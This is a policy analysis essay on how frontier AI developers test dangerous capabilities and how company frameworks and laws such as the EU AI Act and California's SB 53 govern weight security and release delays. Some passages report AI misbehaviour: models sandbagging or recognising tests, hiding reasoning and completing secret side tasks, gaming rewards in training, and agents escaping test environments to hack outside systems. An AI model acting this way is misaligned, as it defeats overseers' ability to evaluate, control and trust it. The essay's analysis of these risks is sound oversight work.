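CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, measures how well a model could do some of the staff's work. It gives the model the code, logs, messages and documents that existed at one point in the company's past. The model has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved, and another model grades its answer against the cause they found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8%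 for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally.

These scores are only a rough guide. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than an earlier model, Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations during the test.

### Why failing a test proves less than passing it

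If a model completes a task even once, the testers know that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may have failed by chance, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

Luck is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that would still produce *n* failures at least 5% of the time is

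*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. After eight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%. Testers would need about 300 failures to bring the limit down to 1%, and an attacker who could try 200 times at that rate would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

More attempts don't help if the testers are getting less out of the model than an attacker could. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that people taking the RNA test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, measured by the cost of their time and its tokens. A larger budget might have raised the model's score. Safety training can also hide abilities, so Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a version of the model without that training. Even that version sometimes refused or did worse on a small share of the tasks.

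A pass is also limited evidence, because it proves only that the model can do the task in the test. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past DNA manufacturers' screening. Anthropic increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

The most useful test for ruling out danger is one that any sufficiently dangerous model would pass, and CoBench is meant to be such a test. A model that scores well below 85% probably can't replace Anthropic's researchers, provided the testers got its best work out of it. A model that scored 90% might still be unable to replace them, because research involves much more than diagnosing faults. Once a model passes, the test can't show whether it is dangerous.

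### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer shows how much more capable the next model is. Anthropic's older biology tests are close to this point. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic says it is hard to tell with full confidence whether the model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, and the tests don't rule it out.

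The tests for automated AI research have lost their value even faster. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low and already expected its methods to saturate. In May, METR agreed that the risk was low but didn't think Anthropic's evidence was good enough to show it (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Most of the tests were saturated, so Anthropic's rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR considered weak evidence.

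Anthropic's own confidence fell over the same period. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview concluded that the model hadn't crossed the research threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In August, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Model 2 with even less confidence, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. By September, Anthropic had stopped running the older automated tests for this threshold because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

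Apart from CoBench, Anthropic now relies mostly on its researchers' experience with the model and on measurements of how fast its research is progressing. The measurements lag, so they could miss a very recent acceleration. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* says that the tests for the highest thresholds have become largely "vibe checks". This is a little harsh, because people who use a model every day would probably notice if it could do their whole job. Their judgement is decent evidence while the model is far from that point, but it will be much less reliable when the model is close, which is when a company most needs to know.

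Other areas have the same difficulty. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for Anthropic's higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities.

Laboratory trials are harder to saturate, but they are slow. Active Site tested models from mid-2025 and reported its results in February 2026. Anthropic has complained that by the time such trials finish, developers have released stronger models. The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If an old model clearly helps novices make a virus, a newer one almost certainly will too, but the newer one might help even if the old one doesn't.

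### How long testing takes

Most of the tests that companies run before a release are much shorter than the novice trial.

| Test or check | Time |
|---|---|
| RNA design | 2 hours of tool use for each attempt |
| RNA design, with graded reports from earlier attempts to learn from | Up to 24 hours of tool use for each attempt |
| Exercise on protecting a crop | 16 hours |
| Check of Mythos Preview before wide internal use | 24 hours |
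| METR's testing of Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days |
| Active Site's trial with novices | 8 weeks in the laboratory, plus preparation and analysis |

A company can run many automated attempts at once, so the eight attempts at the RNA task need not take longer than one. It can also start testing before the model is finished. Anthropic generally tests several versions during training, and its red teams mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1. Testing early saves time, but the company then has to argue that the earlier version was similar enough to the final one.

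Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from wide internal use for 24 hours while it reviewed the model's behaviour to make sure it wouldn't damage the company's systems. This was the first time Anthropic had held a model back for such a review. Staff began using the model on 24 February, six weeks before the system card came out, so testing during those weeks couldn't have delayed the internal research that the model was already helping with.

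Outside testers get less time than the company's own staff and have to take more on trust. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 and ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model did best where it got clear and frequent feedback, and was still below expert level in research judgement.

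Longer access would probably make such conclusions more reliable, but it might also delay the release. Tests can also stop altogether for unrelated reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause in 2026 to secure the company's test environments.

The time a developer spends testing a model is separate from the time it spends building safeguards in response to the results. By 7 April, Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview and decided against a general release, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. The company was still developing the safeguards that later models would need for general release. Any further delay was therefore for building safeguards, although testing had shown they were needed.

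Building safeguards also involves a lot of testing, so it is easy to confuse with capability evaluation. To make the cyber filters for Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the attacks it feared most. It trained a classifier on them, had automated attackers look for ways past it, and added their attacks to the training data. This work tests how well the filters hold up but provides no new information about how dangerous the underlying model is, so any delay it causes should be attributed to safeguards.

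### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Failing a capability test is therefore weaker evidence than passing one, because the failure may be deliberate, while a working attack on Chrome can't be faked even by a model that detects the test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous ability, and that a test detects the ability in 95% of models that have it and don't sandbag. If models never sandbag, the chance that a model has the ability when the test doesn't detect it is about 2%. If models with the ability sandbag 20% of the time, that chance rises to about 9%. The company would need other evidence to bring it back to 2%, and repeating the same test wouldn't be enough if the model sandbagged every time.

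Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Testers often read a model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back, so a model's ability to control what it writes there could weaken one of their main checks.

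The company can also examine the model's internal signals. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured whether the model recognised tests without saying so in its output, and suppressed the signals associated with that recognition. If a model behaves worse with those signals suppressed, its good behaviour in ordinary tests depended partly on recognising them as tests.

In August, Anthropic argued that a model's recognition that it is being tested only partly undermines tests of its behaviour. Zvi thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and far more if the model were dangerously misaligned. Zvi's point is hard to answer with more tests of the same kind, because a model hiding something would have the strongest reason to behave well in them. Anthropic warned in the February version of its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

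### Skipping the test by assuming the worst

A company can avoid further testing by assuming that its model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this whenever the company couldn't rule out a crossing, and Anthropic still makes this assumption for CB-1. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025 while still uncertain whether the model required it.

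This removes the wait for a decisive test, but the company then needs the protections for certain. Take the earlier example, in which testing takes 4 weeks and the required security takes 52. Let *q* be the chance that the test would clear the model. If the company waits for the result before starting any security work,

average delay = 4 + 52 × (1 − *q*) weeks.

Skipping the test always means a 52-week delay, so it is faster on average only if *q* is below 4/52, or about 8%. When the threshold requires only the 9 weeks of deployment safeguards, skipping is faster if *q* is below 4/9, or about 44%. When the protections are quick to build, a company should therefore be much more willing to assume a model has reached the threshold without testing it.

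The company could also start the security work and the test at the same time, and stop the security work if the test shows the model is safe. The average delay would then be 4*q* + 52 × (1 − *q*) weeks, which is never longer than under the other two plans. At *q* = 50%, that is 28 weeks, compared with 30 for testing first and 52 for skipping the test. But the company would waste up to four weeks of security work if the model turned out to be safe.

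Anthropic now loses little time by assuming that a new model has reached the CB-1 threshold. It already has the filters, access controls and weight security that it applies at this threshold, and can use them for each new model with some adjustment. More testing would probably not change what the company does.

At the higher thresholds, skipping evaluation could make the total delay much longer if Anthropic's SL4 recommendation were binding. The recommendation covers CB-2 as well as automated AI research, and Anthropic is at or just below SL3. A company that skipped a few weeks of testing would have to wait until it reached SL4, so security would cause the delay instead of evaluation.

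Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and it restricted access to more kinds of biological research anyway. It did the same for Mythos 5.1. These restrictions are close to what the company's own plan requires above CB-2, but they don't include SL4 security. Anthropic can therefore be cautious about the test result without having to meet the requirement that would take longest.

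## Whether companies and regulators enforce the requirements

A company can avoid a long wait without openly breaking its own policy by raising a capability threshold, leaving some attackers out of its security standard, or turning a promise to wait into a goal. Anthropic has done all three since 2024 and gave reasons each time, so its record is a good test of whether a company keeps its written requirements when they become inconvenient. Governments could prevent this by setting the rules themselves, but so far they have mostly told companies to write their own rules and follow them.

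### What three companies have written down

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was still the latest listed after Anthropic updated the policy's public page on 2 December 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table compares it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), which matches capability thresholds to RAND's security levels.

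| Company and threshold | Weight security | Deployment safeguards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 controls or better | Classifiers, access controls and continual testing | Commitment |
| Anthropic: replacing the scarce experts needed for new weapons | At least ASL-3 | At least ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Commitment |
| The same threshold | Roughly SL4 | Strong enough to stop well-resourced teams | Recommendation |
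| Anthropic: AI with the access and ability to sabotage important work | No level set | Monitoring, and a published account of the risk | Commitment |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Ambitious security research and central records; no level set | Internal testing that beats outside bug hunters | Commitment |
| The same threshold | Roughly SL4, plus controls on every insider up to the chief executive | Strong enough to stop teams backed by leading states | Recommendation |
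| OpenAI: High | Security controls during development | Safeguards against misuse before release | Commitment, with an exception for competitors' behaviour |
| OpenAI: Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has defined a sufficient standard | The same | Commitment, with the same exception |
| Google DeepMind: weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | About SL2 | Internal approval of a safety case before general release | Security is a recommendation; approval is a commitment |
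| Google DeepMind: speeding up AI research | About SL3 | Internal approval of a safety case | Security is a recommendation; approval is a commitment |
| Google DeepMind: automating AI research | About SL4 | Internal approval of a safety case | Security is a recommendation; approval is a commitment |

None of these companies unconditionally promises to reach SL4. Anthropic could complete every security project it has committed to and still be at or just below SL3. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the strictest as written because it stops development, but OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without similar protection.

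Companies' promises about deployment safeguards are generally firmer than their promises about security. Even without considering competition, their written policies therefore make them more likely to delay a model until its filters are ready than until they can defend it against states.

Anthropic has also made promises that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
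- If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a model above that threshold can make a strong case for safety, it will match their protections for its own models above the threshold and wait if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could afford, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily wait. This applies whether or not any model has crossed the threshold.

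None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are close in capability and at least one has weak protections. Theft and careless competitors are also most worrying in that situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its executives.

### The insider clause and the dispute over ASL-3

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published what it called a public commitment to a concrete framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI notes that the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models reached the next level of danger before it could put adequate protections in place.

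Anthropic loosened parts of the framework in October 2024. The framework had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a threshold for stronger protections. Anthropic changed this to a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that the ability didn't warrant ASL-3 at the level it had first considered. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left staff too little time to improve the tests. Both changes are defensible, but they made a pause less likely.

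In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to cover fewer insiders. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, also excluded the people best placed to steal a model, those who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised strong controls against "basic" insider risk, but defined this as risk from people without such access.

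Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May, eight days after the change. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, publicly objected that the company had weakened its requirements just before it had to meet them.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. For biological and chemical weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also thought the few employees able to steal the weights didn't add much to the risk. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about an AI system sabotaging the company's work, which doesn't require theft.

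The first reason is only partly convincing. The small number of possible thieves might make the probability of theft low enough to accept, but one disloyal employee could publish the weights, giving large numbers of people an unguarded model that the company couldn't recall. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of version 2.2, which required a model that could automate junior research to have ASL-3 security but not ASL-3 deployment safeguards. The security standard is largely concerned with theft, so it would be an odd choice if theft hardly mattered. It also protects models from tampering, which may explain some of the choice.

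The timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. Version 2.2 allowed the company to use a stopgap before it had to pause training, so the old clause might have caused extra work but no pause. In the earlier formula for security delays, the change reduced the chance that the standard would be unmet but didn't change the promise to wait.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a model's weights are no more secure than the data centres that run it. Anthropic ran its models on computers owned by Amazon and Google, which also compete with it. Because ASL-3 explicitly covered corporate espionage teams, Habryka thought the standard required protection against a determined effort by those companies, and he doubted that Anthropic had that protection.

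Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. The policy supports Habryka on one point: it required Anthropic to document how models in a third party's environment would meet the same criteria. The standard covers outside spies but not insiders with access, and the policy doesn't settle which group a cloud provider's technician belongs to. If Anthropic counted technicians as insiders, the insider clause may have removed the problem that Habryka described.

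Nobody outside Anthropic could resolve this, because its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard. A gap in the standard is much more serious now that companies rely on their protections to prevent misuse of models that may be dangerous. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows companies' safety practices, pointed out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that leading developers used to say their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. By August 2025 they were saying the models might have those abilities, but that safeguards and security would prevent misuse.

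### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the company's promise to pause with plans for Anthropic itself and separate recommendations for the industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) described three problems with the old approach. Tests often left models in a "zone of ambiguity", where the company could neither rule out danger nor make a strong public case that the danger was high. Governments had acted slowly, and the higher standards might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

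RAND's judgement is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it doesn't explain why SL4 became a recommendation. RAND expected SL4 to be difficult but did not call it impossible. Version 2.2 had required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states, for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic hadn't yet written the ASL-4 standard, and it expected that such a model might need even stronger security. It could have promised SL4 and left only SL5 to the industry or the government.

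Under version 2.2, a model counted as dangerous if Anthropic couldn't rule the danger out, so ambiguous test results made protections more likely to be compulsory. A cautious rule is supposed to work this way, though it is frustrating for a company that suspects its model is safe. Version 3.0 removed much of the burden that an ambiguous result placed on Anthropic, but it didn't make the tests more conclusive.

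The earlier policy already had an exception for competitors. If another developer reached a threshold without equivalent protections and so created a serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The earlier promise to wait was therefore already conditional, but Version 3.0 changed the default. Anthropic used to wait unless competitors gave it a reason not to, and now it generally carries on unless competitors' behaviour triggers one of its promises to wait. When it made the change, Anthropic said no careful company had yet had to stop while careless ones went ahead.

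Later versions mostly changed the definitions and the oversight. In February, a model crossed the research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it can either fully replace Anthropic's researchers, at up to five times their cost, or double the pace of progress.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline in which computing power and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold. Doubled progress would fit two years of this growth into one, which requires a combined 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to achieve that increase.

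Version 3.4 also clarified that Anthropic wouldn't count it as dramatic acceleration if AI did so much research that progress would be half as fast without it, but a chip shortage kept the overall pace constant. That situation could easily arise, and excluding it makes sense if the danger is progress that keeps getting faster. But a thief with plenty of chips might not be limited in the same way, so the model could be worth protecting from states before it crossed the threshold.

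Some duties under the policy may already apply. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish item relaying Financial Times reporting, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This is weak evidence of what the company must now do.

### Whether it makes sense to stop alone

Karnofsky defends the revision by arguing that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful competitors, and may end up with less influence and less ability to do safety research. He also argues that goals a company honestly means to pursue are better than promises it will break under pressure.

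The force of the first defence depends on how far ahead the company is. Suppose it leads by *L* weeks and has to wait *D* weeks, while its nearest competitor neither speeds up nor slows down. Then

delay to the frontier = the smaller of *L* and *D*.

If *D* is larger than *L*, the company also finishes *D* − *L* weeks behind. A company with a 13-week lead that waits 9 weeks for deployment safeguards delays the frontier by 9 weeks and still leads by 4. If it instead waits 52 weeks for security, it delays the frontier by only 13 weeks and ends up 39 weeks behind. Karnofsky's argument is therefore much stronger against a long security pause than against a short wait for safeguards.

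Anthropic's promise to wait while it leads works the same way. In this example, the promise would lapse after about 13 weeks, with roughly three quarters of the security work unfinished. It could make safeguards binding but would rarely make a company finish a year of security hardening.

But the calculation assumes that the competitor has to build its own model. If the competitor can steal the leader's weights, the leader's progress speeds up the developer that Karnofsky is worried about. A company that continues with weak security may keep its position against honest competitors while losing its lead over a state that steals its weights. The defence is therefore weaker for weight security than for other protections, unless strong security is so far off that a pause wouldn't make it achievable.

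Other companies might also follow one company's example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a careful practice and attracts staff who value it, which pushes competitors to adopt it too. If this works for safety research and testing, it might work for a pause. But Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wants to slow it instead. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capability progress must slow so that work on preventing risks could catch up.

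In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence as well as better safety, so it draws its competitors into both races. He also notes that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. They disagree mostly about whether Anthropic's example is good enough to justify the extra speed, and Mowshowitz calls the example "woefully inadequate".

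Anthropic's behaviour in November 2026 suggests that a company acting alone can afford at least a short delay. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve weight security, though no unconditional rule in its policy required this. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have reacted to something else in the announcement, and they might be less patient with a year's pause, but the jump is evidence that not every voluntary delay is commercially ruinous.

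#### Are honest goals better than broken promises?

The second defence is easier to test because Anthropic publishes its goals and reports on them. It planned to develop, by 1 January 2027, an automated way of finding jailbreaks at least as good as its outside bug hunters, but had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October. The study of extreme security was postponed, but it also broadly achieved its aims.

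This is a reasonable record for less than a year, and a public deadline probably made both projects harder to neglect. But Anthropic chooses its own goals and aims for ones that are "ambitious, yet achievable". Meeting them shows that it can deliver what it expects to deliver, but gives little evidence of what it would do if a necessary protection turned out to take two years longer than a model, which is the situation the old promise was meant for.

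Anthropic's new policy still commits it to maintaining ASL-3 protections, publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, and waiting in some circumstances, so Mowshowitz's earlier complaint that the policy contains only statements of intent goes too far. The complaint is much closer to the truth for protection against states, where Anthropic has committed to research but not to any security level.

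GovAI says in its comments that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If legislators copy what companies already promise, a company that turns a requirement into a recommendation also makes later laws less likely to include it. But a promise isn't a very good model for a law if the company that made it has publicly called it unworkable, so there is some value in being honest about that early.

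### Who can overrule the company

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether the protections are adequate. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models being just as risky, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. This is a real check, but a company close to its competitors will probably make that argument often, and the directors who judge it also have a duty to consider the business.

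Outside experts can criticise but can't stop a model. Anthropic must get an external review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request one. Reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, receive a nearly complete report and have about 30 days to comment publicly. The company may already be using the model by then.

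Anthropic also commissions a yearly check on whether it followed the policy's procedures. The check doesn't cover whether the outcome was safe, so Anthropic could pass even if a state could easily steal its weights, provided it had described the weakness properly.

Employees may have more influence than any of these reviewers. At least 200 of them see the complete Risk Report, they can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic says it won't use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. A company that depends on a few hard-to-replace researchers has good reason to listen to them. But employees can only hold the company to what its policy says, so they can't make a recommendation binding.

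### What the European Union can do

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and reduce large-scale risks. They must also report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't tie "adequate" to a RAND security level, so competent inspectors could disagree about whether SL3 is enough.

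The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories set a security goal specifying which attackers they intend to resist, which must include outsiders who don't work for a state as well as insiders. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. The Code requires more protection against insiders than ASL-3 did after May 2025, though each company still largely decides how strong an insider it should expect.

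Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). In principle, the Commission could find a model's security inadequate, order improvements, and keep the model off the market until the developer makes them.

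Stopping the company from training the model or using it internally would be much harder. The Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Signatories to the Code agree to protect models throughout their life, including during development, but this is easier to enforce against a company that wants to sell in Europe. An American developer could withhold a model from European customers and keep using it to build the next one.

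A fine would probably be cheaper than strict security. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, while losing 20% of the useful work from a $40 billion computing budget, as in the earlier example, would cost $8 billion a year. A company that cared only about money would rather pay the fine. The power to restrict sales is a stronger threat, because losing European customers could cost the company far more than the fine.

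The Commission hasn't yet shown how it will use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption puts this testing outside the Commission's authority. The cases are about containment rather than weight security, but they could settle how much of a company's internal work the Act covers, which would affect both.

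### California and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they test for dangerous abilities and protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

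California's SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but lets each company choose much of what it promises. A company can revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the state's attorney general can't enforce a recommendation just because it appears in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

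The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about $4.5 million an hour on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine would equal about 13 minutes of that spending. A public lawsuit would damage the company's reputation much more than the fine would damage its finances. SB 53 doesn't let the state block a model, and a company that accurately described its weak security might not be breaking the law.

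Federal action in 2026 has relied on agreements with the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The controls cover models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and whether models hack systems they shouldn't, but they don't require companies to protect weights from theft.

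The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms similarly. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An outside auditor could still find serious security problems if a company allowed an audit, but the accord would not give the government power to make the company delay a release.

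Amodei wants Congress to go further. Amodei's November 2026 essay outlines five parts of a possible law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, government agencies could block training or deployment if a model reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the federal law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

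| Rule | Weight security | Evaluation | Could it stop a model for weak security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | Compulsory, including adversarial tests | Yes, by restricting European sales, but probably not by stopping training |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow the company's own practices | Publish and follow the company's own approach | No, it can only impose penalties |
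| White House accord | None among the four layers | Internal monitoring and outside auditors | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | Better security above certain thresholds | Compulsory tests by agencies or outside organisations | Yes, including by stopping training, if Congress passed it |

A government power to block training would answer Karnofsky's main objection within the United States, because a careful company would no longer have to stop alone. It wouldn't apply to foreign developers. The government would also have to decide which security level is enough. If legislators chose SL4 before any company had reached it, security could become the binding constraint almost immediately.

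The proposed speed limit could delay AI research however secure a company is. For 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. That is about 9 to 13 weeks, similar to the time needed for deployment safeguards in the earlier example. A company could use this time for testing and security, but it would cover at most a quarter of a 52-week hardening programme. Anthropic has started with a voluntary two-week wait.

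## What has actually delayed frontier models in 2025 and 2026

The longest completed hold on a model's release in 2026 lasted 63 days, during which Anthropic built safeguards against misuse. Holds on training mostly had other causes, such as faulty training tasks and models that got out of their test environments. Weight security was a stated reason for two holds on training, but not the only reason for either.

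There is less evidence from 2025. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May. In June, OpenAI set out stronger safeguards and security controls as its models approached the High threshold for biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Neither company appears to have published dates showing that these measures delayed a frontier model. Both started preparing while they were still unsure how dangerous their models were, which may have given them enough time to avoid a delay.

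Most of the dates below come from the companies themselves, mainly Anthropic's August post on alignment and security, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the last column, "containment" means keeping models from reaching systems outside their test or training environments.

| When (2026) | What the company held back | How long | Stated cause | What ended the hold | Kind of cause |
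|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: training of Mythos Preview | Three days of training discarded | The model was gaming its rewards | Restart from an earlier copy, with corrected tasks | Training quality |
| February | Anthropic: wide internal use of Mythos Preview | 24 hours | The model might damage internal systems | A review of its behaviour | Evaluation |
| April | Anthropic: changes to training tasks | About a month | Faulty tasks | Rebuilt systems and new checks on the tasks | Training quality |
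| April to early summer | Anthropic: most new product features | Two to three months for most teams | Exposure to attack was growing faster than defences | Teams met set criteria | Security, but no model named |
| 7 April to 9 June | Anthropic: general release of a Mythos-class model | 63 days | Hacking ability | Safeguards for Fable 5 | Evaluation and safeguards |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic: all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days | A US national security order | The government lifted the order | Government order |
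| Summer | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Break-in at Hugging Face | Hardened systems and wider monitoring | Containment |
| Summer, to 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Several weeks | The break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability | New safety and security requirements | Containment and evaluation |
| 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI: parts of Astra's development, and its release | Up to 27 days | OpenAI couldn't rule out critical hacking ability | Stronger safeguards and security | Evaluation and safeguards, with some weight security |
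| From about 30 July | Anthropic: hacking tests and higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks for much of the training | Models had broken into outside systems | Live monitoring and stronger isolation | Containment |
| November | Anthropic: main training of its next model | At least six weeks | Partly to improve weight security | No end reported | Partly weight security |

### Mythos-class models waited for their filters

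On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software. It had said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. Her explanation is more believable than one offered only after the wait, because Anthropic had named this condition in April.

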